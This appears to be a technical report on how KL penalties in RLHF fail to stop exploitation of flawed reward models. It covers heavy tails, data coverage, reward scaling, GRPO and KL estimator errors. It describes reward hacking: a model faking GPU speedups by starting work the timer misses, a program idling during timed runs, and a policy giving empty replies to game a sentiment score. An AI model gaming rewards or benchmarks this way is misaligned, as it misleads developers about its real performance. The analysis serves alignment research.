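A model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many responses, so its scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a distribution is still effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it over its actual range. Pinsker's inequality can be used to work out how large those values must be. If all scores lie in an interval of length R, the average score can rise by at most R·√(KL/2). With scores between 0 and 10, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 1 point, so a gain of 15 at the same divergence requires scores that span a range of at least 150.

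The theorem also proves only that the bad policies exist. According to the paper, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, so the true reward could still improve. The outliers are also hard to find. In the third row of the table, the reference gives a suitable response once in a trillion attempts, and an algorithm that learns from its own samples would probably not see one in a billion samples. It could still reach the outliers in stages if milder versions of the same flaw are common and score well.

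As with normal noise, the result depends heavily on whether the developer fixes β or the divergence. Suppose the true reward is standard normal under the reference policy, and one response in a million, regardless of quality, mistakenly gets an extra 1,000 points.

| Reward model and setting | β | KL divergence | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, β fixed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
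| Flawed, β fixed | 1 | 14.3 | 1,001 | 1 |
| Flawed, divergence fixed | 92 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.011 |

With β fixed at 1, almost all of the optimal policy's responses are overrated, but they are as good as any others because the error is independent of quality. If the developer instead raises β until the divergence is back at 0.5 nats, almost all of that divergence goes toward exploiting the error, and 99% of the true gain disappears. *Catastrophic Goodhart* predicts this outcome for training with a capped divergence. In its model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it cheats and how extreme the cheating is. More extreme cheating raises the score while adding little divergence, and once the score is very high, giving up quality lowers it less than cheating less often would.

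### Measuring the tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavier than exponential. The chat responses are the better test because the theorem concerns scores under the reference policy, and no developer starts from a policy that outputs random tokens.

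Samples of this size cannot show what happens once in a million responses, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24. Llama would produce it with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸², so a policy that produces it 1% of the time has a divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score rises by about 0.02. (The paper prints 0.0257, but the factors next to it multiply to 0.019, probably because of a lost minus sign.) For a sub-Gaussian reward, the square-root limit allows a gain of up to 5.2σ at the same divergence. The search therefore found no sequence that raises the average score much at a small divergence, though it covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

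These measurements are of the reward, but in the theorem the damage comes from the error. The paper argues that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would have to be cancelled by another heavy-tailed quantity. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) objects that nobody can observe the tail of the error for a general-purpose system, and treats harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default. The objection is a good reason not to assume light tails, but weak evidence for heavy ones.

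Estimating tails is difficult even for scores that researchers can observe. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) had a toxicity classifier score completions from four language models and estimated the tail index of the scores. This index is positive for power laws, zero for exponential tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. On 30,000 prompts per model, it came out between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. But the classifier's output is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so it cannot have a power-law tail. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0. Sample size also mattered. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

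Zhou also scored each completion by how unlikely its text was under a judge model. The standard tail curve did not fit these scores for any of the four models, so the estimates provide little evidence. Even a reliable index of zero would not show that the exponential average is finite, because lognormal distributions have an index of zero and an infinite exponential average.

Tails may also change during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a policy to attack a reward model directly with unusual token sequences. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the rating from a second reward model rose and then fell. This shows that optimisation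 can reach outliers that ordinary sampling misses, but it does not confirm the theorem, which concerns tails under the reference policy.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. The second reward model's rating again rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty in place. However, the 8th power also turns a score of 3 into 6,561, which at an unchanged β makes the penalty much weaker relative to the reward. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the heavy tail from the effect of the change in scale.

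Agent tasks are a more likely source of heavy tails, because their rewards are often measurements with no natural maximum. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to speed up programs for graphics chips and rewarded it for the speedup. Over 250 tasks, the median speedup was 1.42-fold, the mean 3.12-fold and the largest 120-fold. This spread is across tasks rather than across responses to one task, and much of it reflects real improvement. But the model also found that it could start extra streams of work that the timer didn't measure, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup although the programs ran no faster.

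*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of task, reports a more extreme case. A program computed the answer in the first pass, when the benchmark checked it, and did nothing in the timed repetitions. Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so the error in the measured speedup grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero.

### Clipping and squashing the reward

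A developer can rule out extreme scores by clipping them to a fixed range or passing them through a function that levels off. If the resulting proxy reward has a range of R, the optimal policy makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. The harm is then finite whenever the reference's average true reward is. If the true reward also has a limited range R∗, the error span is at most R + R∗, and the earlier bound gives

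harm ≤ (R + R∗)²/(8β).

When both rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound on harm is 1/(2β). Harm cannot exceed 1 in that case, so the bound is informative only for β above 1/2. Bounding the reward therefore keeps the bound on harm finite at any temperature, but that bound is useful only if β is large relative to the reward's range.

The developer has to bound the reward of each response rather than the average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that if training maximises a squashed version of the average reward, a policy can get close to the maximum with almost no divergence from the reference policy, so nearly all near-optimal policies have a true reward close to the reference level.

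Clipping can also introduce errors when the true reward is heavy-tailed. The paper's example is a trading agent, whose profits and losses are sometimes enormous. With clipped rewards, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The proxy is then light-tailed while the error is heavy-tailed, a combination the paper otherwise treats as unusual.

In experiments, how the reward is bounded matters a great deal. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model on several versions of the same reward. Another language model then compared the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning.

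| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

The clipping limits move with the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the scores. The sigmoid has a fixed ceiling, and its value is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that a rater prefers the response to the reference answer. It also shrinks all differences in score at least fourfold, which amounts to raising the temperature if the KL coefficient stays the same. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to more stable training of the network that estimates future rewards, and they found a smaller effect with an algorithm that lacks this network. The results support using bounded rewards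 in practice, but they don't show that heavy tails caused the original failure.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps the reward for an agent that writes programs for graphics chips. A program earns 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 for speed, with the maximum reached at a fourfold speedup. A faked 120-fold speedup therefore earns no more than a real fourfold one. But total rewards can still differ by 2.9 and the KL coefficient is 0.01, so the optimal policy could make a program that cheats the timer up to exp(290) times as likely as the reference policy does.

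## Can the reward error be known where the policy ends up?

Every bound so far takes the reward error as given. Game theorists can usually do the same, because they write down the payoffs themselves and then ask how behaviour changes if one is off by a certain amount. A language model developer must estimate the error by comparing the reward model's scores with human judgements, and most of the judged responses come from the reference policy or models close to it. Training then moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, which may be rare in those data.

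### A low average error is not enough

The bound on harm depends on the average of exp(e/β) under the reference policy, but a test on held-out responses measures something closer to the average squared error. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a million by 1 and scores all the others correctly. Its mean squared error is one in a million whatever the value of β, but the average of exp(e/β) rises from about 1.02 at β = 0.1 to about 486 at β = 0.05.

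| Temperature | Average of exp(e/β) | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 1.0001 | 0.00003 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.002 |
| β = 0.05 | 486 | 0.31 |
| β = 0.02 | 5·10¹⁵ | 0.72 |

An error of this size is negligible only if its frequency p is well below exp(−1/β). A developer who checks n randomly drawn responses and finds no error can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. After 30,000 checks with no error, this bound is 1 in 10,000, which keeps p·exp(1/β) below 1 only if β is at least 0.11. Halving that minimum β would take 300 million such checks, because it is inversely proportional to log(n/3).

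Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough expected error on the data guarantees low regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, and similar problems remain when training penalizes departures from the reference policy. For example, if the data give every response a probability of at least p, an average absolute error of ε means that no single error exceeds ε/p, so a small enough ε keeps regret low. But a language model's rarest responses have such tiny probabilities that no achievable ε makes this limit useful.

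### Rare behaviour is cheap

The KL penalty would still protect the developer if the misjudged responses were expensive to reach. Take any kind of response, such as answers that open by flattering the user, and let p be the probability that the reference gives one. The cheapest policy that always flatters is the reference with all the other answers removed. Each remaining answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is exactly

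log(1/p).

If one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers opens with flattery, a policy that always opens with flattery has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference, and one that does so half the time has a divergence of 2.8 nats. The answers of the policy that always flatters are as fluent and varied as the reference's flattering answers. At β = 0.1, switching from the reference to constant flattery increases the KL-penalized objective if it raises the average proxy reward by more than 0.69.

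Reported KL budgets are large enough to make very rare behaviours certain. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a language model under hard limits of 10 and 20 nats per 256-token transcript. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 certain, and 20 nats can do the same for one with a probability of 1 in 485 million.

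A policy can use a whole budget of 10 nats on the few tokens that commit it to a behaviour, after which the reference itself predicts more of the same. Spread evenly over 256 tokens, the same budget would be about 0.04 nats per token, which would make a typical chosen token only 4% more likely than under the reference. If a developer holds the divergence per token at 0.04 and lets responses grow to 2,560 tokens, the total rises to about 100 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

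### Coverage

Coverage is how well data from the reference policy represent another policy's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) measure it in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by the average of π(y)/π0(y) over responses drawn from π. This coefficient, C, is 1 for the reference itself and 1/p for the policy that always flatters.

The coefficient determines how far accuracy on the reference's responses carries over to the new policy's. An average over π is the same as an average over π0 in which each response has weight π(y)/π0(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

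E_π[|e|] ≤ √C · √(E₀[e²]).

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this inequality to bound the effect of reward error in RLHF. There, a mismatch between the prompts in the labelled data and the prompts in use multiplies √C by a further factor. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is 0.05. If a policy always does something the reference does once in 100 answers, its average error could be as high as 0.5. If the reference does it once in 1,000 answers, the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

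A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage. By Jensen's inequality, the coverage coefficient C is at least exp(KL), but it can be far larger. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, one policy raises the probability of extreme scores from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Its KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, but its C is about a million.

The temperature β does limit how much more likely the optimal policy can make a response. As with clipped rewards, the factor is at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of the proxy reward. A top-scoring response comes close to this limit if it is rare and almost everything else scores at the bottom of the range. With R = 1, the limit is 148 at β = 0.2, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The chi-squared penalty that Huang and colleagues propose keeps the factor to the order of 1 + R/β.

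Guarantees in this field differ in which policies the data must cover. Under single-policy concentrability, the number of labels needed depends only on how well the data cover the policy that the developer hopes to match. If the reference often gives decent answers, the trained policy will be about as good as those answers, even if the data cover little else. It also can't end up much worse than the reference, because the reference's own concentrability coefficient is 1. Under all-policy concentrability, the number of labels depends on the worst-covered policy that training might select, so one gap in the data can make the guarantee useless.

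Methods that simply maximise a fitted reward generally get only the all-policy kind. To get the single-policy kind, a method normally has to be pessimistic, meaning it marks down responses whose rewards the data leave uncertain. The KL penalty marks down responses that the policy has made more likely, but Huang and colleagues argue that it does so too weakly, because it grows only with the logarithm of π(y)/π0(y).

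### An example in which no temperature works well

To show this, Huang and colleagues construct a case with n labelled comparisons and four possible responses to a prompt.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Useless | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The developer knows that one of the two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. The n comparisons contain 2n responses, and for large n the chance that none of them is rare is about 13.5%. In that case the data fit both possibilities equally well, and the reward model may give the higher reward to the wrong response. No method could find the rare good response from such data, but a cautious method should do at least about as well as always giving the safe response, which half the data cover.

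The paper's KL-based method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Here DPO is equivalent to fitting the reward and then taking the logit policy. Under that policy, the bad response is exp(1/(2β))/n times as likely as the safe one. The two are equally likely at β = 1/(2·log n), and the bad response is more likely when β is lower.

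With only this prompt, a somewhat higher temperature solves the problem. At β = 1/log n, the policy loses only about 1/√n compared with always giving the safe response. The paper's full construction therefore adds a second, equally frequent prompt, on which the safe response is better than the others by only log 2/(2·log n), or 0.05 for n = 1,000. The reward model scores the responses to this prompt correctly, but a temperature high enough to prevent a large loss on the first prompt makes the policy nearly indifferent between the responses on the second.

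| Temperature (n = 1,000) | Bad response, first prompt | Safe response, first prompt | Safe response, second prompt | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.1% | 62% | 51% | 0.107 |
| β = 0.145 | 3% | 94% | 59% | 0.025 |
| β = 0.1 | 13% | 87% | 62% | 0.043 |
| β = 0.072 | 50% | 50% | 67% | 0.133 |
| β = 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 73% | 0.246 |

At the best temperature, the loss relative to always giving the safe response is 0.025, which most developers would accept. But if we rebuild the example for larger n, the best achievable loss shrinks only as 1/log n, while the chi-squared method's loss shrinks as 1/√n. The best achievable loss is still about 0.006 with a million comparisons and 0.0025 with a trillion. The construction is a worst case, with only two candidate reward functions and a tie that is always broken against the developer. Even so, it shows a real weakness in using one β for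 both prompts with large reward errors and prompts where the correct differences in reward are small.

If training is a game between two policies, even single-policy coverage is not enough. Huang and colleagues describe two preference games in which no response is more than twice as likely under an equilibrium policy as under the reference. For any algorithm and any dataset size, some opponent in at least one of the games beats the trained policy at least about 53% of the time, averaged over datasets. The data may show how the equilibrium responses do against each other, but not how they do against an opponent whose responses are missing from the data.

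### When the reference is only an imitation

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is safe and defined harm as doing worse than it. In practice the reference is a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues ask whether a policy that stays close to this model also stays close to how people behave.

A policy that is close to an imitator of a trusted person can still be far from the person, because the KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose the imitator matches the person except that it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action the person never takes. The imitation is excellent, since the divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy that always takes the action is 6.9 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the person. Training penalises an imitator heavily for ruling out things that people do, but hardly at all for leaving a little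 probability on things they never do.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that starts with every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives a hypothesis of k bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ. Any hypothesis that fits the data so far can be changed so that the person behaves as before until some unprecedented event occurs, and from then on pursues near-maximal reward. The changed hypothesis makes the same predictions as the original on all past data, so it fits them equally well. Its program is longer only by the code for recognising the event and finding the rewarding policy. If this takes Δ bits, the imitator gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight to such hypotheses. A policy that switches to pursuing reward after the event then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most log(1/p) with p = 2^(−Δ), or about 0.7 nats per bit.

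The KL penalty doesn't depend on how safely the trusted person behaved or on how long the policy keeps pursuing reward. More training data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. The paper proves that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier work. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, and a real language model may rule out strange behaviour either more firmly or less firmly than an ideal reasoner would. They acknowledge this as the main limitation of the result.

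The researchers' experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference and the environment. The trained policy wrote a teacher's lines, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote a student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token, but the policy either never improved or found a high-reward strategy and stopped responding to the penalty. They then built the limits of 10 and 20 nats into the policy.

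The policy learned to give empty replies. Mixtral tends to continue a pattern, so after a few empty replies from the teacher, the student's replies became empty too. The classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, and empty replies are so short that many of them fit into 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the policy used much of its KL budget on the first few empty replies, after which further ones added almost nothing to the KL divergence. When transcripts were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teacher better than the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

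This confirms that a policy can adopt a simple, unwanted behaviour while keeping a small KL divergence from a real language model. It is weaker evidence that imperfect imitation is the cause. The researchers consider it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps saying nothing, and infer that the 10-nat policy is more than 10 nats from the human data, but they did not measure that frequency. If such conversations were common enough, a policy could stay silent and remain within 10 nats of even a perfect imitator. The experiment also covers only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had not learned to earn much reward.

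They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. If one of those hypotheses is true, an action that the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and any policy within a KL budget of this imitator is within the same budget of the person. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

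### What fresh labels can do

The case for the KL penalty starts from the loss in the regularised objective J, which is proportional to the squared reward error divided by β. With n labels, a reward model's typical error shrinks as 1/√n, so the loss shrinks as 1/(βn). Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove a rate of this kind for RLHF, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. To bring the loss in J below ε, a developer needs on the order of 1/(βε) labels, compared with 1/ε² without the penalty. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this is 10,000 labels instead of a million, ignoring constants and the complexity of the reward model. Harm can never exceed the loss in J, so the same number of labels also keeps harm below ε.

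These results use a coverage measure, D², that accounts for how a reward model generalises. For any two reward functions that the model could learn, we can divide their squared disagreement on one response by their average squared disagreement on the reference's responses. D² is the largest value this ratio can take. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, a well-chosen reference can bring D² down to the order of d, however many responses there are. A response that the reference almost never gives may then be well covered if its features are common, but a string of gibberish with unusual features would not be.

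Zhao and colleagues collect labels in two stages. They first label responses from the reference, fit a reward and train a policy, and then label that policy's own responses and fit the reward again. The number of labels needed is on the order of

max(D²/β², 1/(βε)).

Poor coverage therefore adds a fixed number of initial labels instead of multiplying the total number required. With D² = 1,000, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 100,000 labels. Without the second stage, the corresponding bound is D²/(βε), or 10 million.

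The second stage helps because optimising at a moderate β makes reward errors frequent enough for people to find. Suppose the reference gives a flawed answer once in 100,000 responses, and the reward model scores that answer 1 and everything else 0. A sample of 2,000 labelled responses from the reference has only a 2% chance of including the flawed answer. A policy trained at β = 0.2 gives it 0.15% of the time, so 2,000 of its responses will include about three examples. The developer can then correct the reward before lowering β to 0.1, at which the policy would otherwise have given the flawed answer 18% of the time.

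A developer who has only the original data cannot avoid the multiplication. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) achieve the 1/ε rate with a pessimistic reward estimate when the data cover only the optimal policy, but they prove that the number of labels must grow in proportion to that policy's coverage coefficient. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) work out how the rate depends on the temperature β when the learner estimates each response's reward separately. Let C now be the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference's, and let M be C times the number of prompts times the number of responses. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss in J after n labels is M/(βn) if β is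 above √(M/n), and √(M/n) otherwise. With M = 1,000 and n = 100,000, for example, the penalty speeds up learning only at temperatures above 0.1.

Pessimism is not strictly necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a 1/ε rate for the ordinary logit policy on the fitted reward. The proof relies on the growth factor, which keeps every policy that could be optimal within a bounded ratio of the reference, so no blind spot is infinitely bad. Ji and colleagues compare the guarantees with and without pessimism for rewards between 0 and 1. Without pessimism, the number of labels guaranteed to be enough contains a factor of exp(1/β) in place of the pessimistic guarantee's measure of coverage. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 0.05, so "efficient" is a fair description only when β is not too small.

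Generalisation bounds for RLHF have the same weak point. Tang and colleagues split the gap between a policy's measured and true performance into sampling error, reward error and an error from capping the log-ratios in the KL penalty. Sampling error is easy to reduce. It is below 0.045 with 95% probability for a fixed policy tested on 10,000 prompts, with four responses to each, β = 0.1 and log-ratios capped at 5. The bound on reward error is √C times the error on the labelled data, and testing the policy on more prompts doesn't reduce it. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that the loss on new prompts shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts. But they assume that the true rewards are available, so their result doesn't cover a wrong reward.

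The sample-size guarantees also assume that the reward model can represent the true reward and that labels are correct on average. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, fresh labels on the policy's outputs will repeat the mistake, and the learned reward will converge to what the raters prefer.

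## Does setting the KL coefficient in training fix the temperature?

Most of the guarantees so far hold for the exact optimum of the penalised objective at a known β. In practice, a developer sets β and trains a neural network for a limited number of steps. The resulting policy may have a temperature very different from β, or may not follow the logit rule at any temperature.

### The scale of the rewards

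The logit policy depends only on r̂/β, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. Multiplying the rewards by 10 also makes the error span s ten times larger, which increases the exponent s/β in the bound on movement by the same factor. A value of β therefore means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalised its reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses. It used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At the optimum, a score one standard deviation higher multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000 when β = 0.1 and by about 3·10¹⁴ when β = 0.03.

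Some programs keep re-estimating the standard deviation during training. If it falls from 2 to 0.5 as the policy's answers become more alike, the same β gives a quarter of the original temperature. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which combines several rewards, avoids this drift by measuring the statistics once, before training, on responses from the supervised fine-tuned model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction doesn't affect the temperature, but the division gives each prompt its own. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with large groups the divisor becomes the standard deviation of rewards under the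 current policy. With an exact KL penalty, the temperature in the original reward units is then β times that standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. At β = 0.04, a library default that Vojnovic and Yun cite, the temperature is 0.02 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.004 on one that it solves once in 100 attempts.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that small reward errors can have large effects. Suppose 1% of the reference's answers to a prompt contain a harmless-looking flaw, and the reward model overrates these by 0.01 and scores all the others equally. Ordinary RLHF at β = 0.04 raises the flawed answers' share to 1.3%. GRPO with large groups raises it to over 99%, and would do the same if the error were 0.0001, because the division cancels the size of the error. In groups of two, the better-scoring response gets +1 and the other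 −1, however close their scores are. Vojnovic and Yun note that dropping the division and using the ordinary KL penalty restores the logit policy.

### Aiming for a fixed divergence

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, the researchers therefore let a controller adjust β:

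β ← β·(1 + 0.1·x), with x = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The target was 6 nats when the model was trained to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text. *Pixelis* (2026), a method for visual reasoning, uses a more elaborate controller that holds the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token, or 50 to 100 nats over 500 tokens, and lets β range from 0.001 to 100.

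If the errors are sub-Gaussian, holding the divergence at K nats limits overstatement to σ√(2K), whatever the value of β. That is 3.5σ at 6 nats and 4.5σ at 10. A controller also corrects for any rescaling of the rewards. But K is an average over prompts, so the divergence can be well above K on some of them. The cap also doesn't limit how much more likely a single response becomes.

The temperature now depends on the rewards. For a normally distributed proxy reward with variance V, the logit policy reaches a KL divergence of K nats at β = √(V/(2K)), which is 0.22 when V = 1 and K = 10. If all responses were equally good and their scores differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the policy would hardly move at a fixed β of 0.22. A controller with a target of 10 nats would lower β to 0.00022 and select for the noise as strongly as it would have selected for quality. A controller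 that raises β when the divergence is too high but never lowers it would avoid this.

Controllers can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run with adaptive control, starting at β = 0.05, in which the reward began to drop midway. It attributes the drop to the KL term, which grew until it dominated the reward because the policy had already moved far from the reference.

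### Estimating the penalty

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. The usual estimators are k1, k2 and k3, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post. Each is a function of the ratio δ = π0(y)/π(y) for a sampled response y. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

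| Estimator | Formula | Average equals the KL divergence | Correct gradient in the reward | Correct gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log δ | yes | yes | no (averages zero) |
| k2 | (log δ)²/2 | no | no | yes |
| k3 | δ − 1 − log δ | yes | no | no (reversed KL) |

An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient, because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often that response occurs, but differentiating the estimate captures only the change in the log-ratios. For k1, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so including k1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient without adding a penalty.

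Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found such mistakes in several open-source projects and published algorithms. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with k1 in the loss and β set to 0.5. Its training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty. The effective β was zero, and at that value the bounds give no protection beyond what a best responder has.

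GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which does restrain the policy, but less than it should. If the policy has made a response 1,000 times as likely, the correct gradient pulls it back with a weight of log 1,000, or 6.9. The weight from k3 is 1 − δ, or 0.999, and it can never exceed 1. Tang and Munos show that k3 in the loss penalises KL(π0‖π), with the two policies swapped, and that the optimum is no longer a logit policy but

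π(y) = β·π0(y)/(λ − r̂(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

This formula gives much weaker protection against a wrong reward. In this report's first example, 1% of the reference's answers cite invented sources, and the reward model scores them 2 points above the rest. At β = 0.5, the logit policy gives such answers 36% of the time, and the k3 policy gives them 75% of the time. The difference is far larger for the string of gibberish that the reference produces with probability 10⁻²⁰ and the reward model scores at 10. At β = 1, the logit policy produces it with probability 2·10⁻¹⁶, and the k3 policy produces it 90% of the time. The swapped divergence averages over the reference's responses, so it barely depends on how rare the gibberish is. Here it is only 2.3 nats, because the policy gives the other responses a tenth as often as the reference does.

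In practice, the program would never sample the gibberish, so it would never learn to produce it. The protection then comes from the limits of the search, not the penalty.

These figures also treat each response as a single choice. Programs usually apply a loss token by token, and Tang and Munos point out that this omits each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. This omission affects even k2, whose gradient in the loss is otherwise correct.

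*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, it was unstable in several runs. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its scores on mathematics tests were higher by a relative 6% for one model and 16% for the other. The rewards came from an automatic check of the answers, so these experiments show that the correct gradient helps learning, but they don't show whether it reduces the exploitation of a wrong reward.

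Another error arises when a program reuses responses from a slightly older version of the policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's KL term is then missing a factor, the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. Shah and colleagues report that none of the four configurations they tested has the correct gradient in this setting.

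Newer estimators try to get both the value and the gradient right. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sums the exact contributions of selected top tokens at each position and samples only from the rest. In diffusion language models, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found k2 the most stable. With k1, the estimated divergence fell below zero as the policy drifted away, even though the true divergence can't be negative.

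### Clipped log-ratios

A few sampled responses with extreme log-ratios can destabilise training, so some programs clip log(π(y)/π0(y)) to between −τ and τ. Tang and colleagues analyse the resulting trade-off. A lower τ reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data doesn't remove.

When the reward is wrong, clipping weakens the penalty where it is most needed, on responses that the policy makes much more likely than the reference does. Once a response is more than exp(τ) times as likely as under the reference, its penalty stays at βτ however much more likely it becomes. With β = 1 and τ = 5, a policy that always produces the gibberish has a penalty of 5 instead of 46. Its proxy reward is 10, so it scores far above the reference on the clipped objective. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and τ = 5, the largest possible penalty is 0.5, so any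 behaviour that raises the reward by more than 0.5 improves the clipped objective, however rare it was under the reference.

### Stopping before the optimum

Training starts at the reference policy, where the KL divergence is zero whatever the value of β. A run with no penalty will end with a small divergence if it stops early or uses a low learning rate. A low measured divergence is therefore no evidence that the penalty works or that the policy follows the logit rule.

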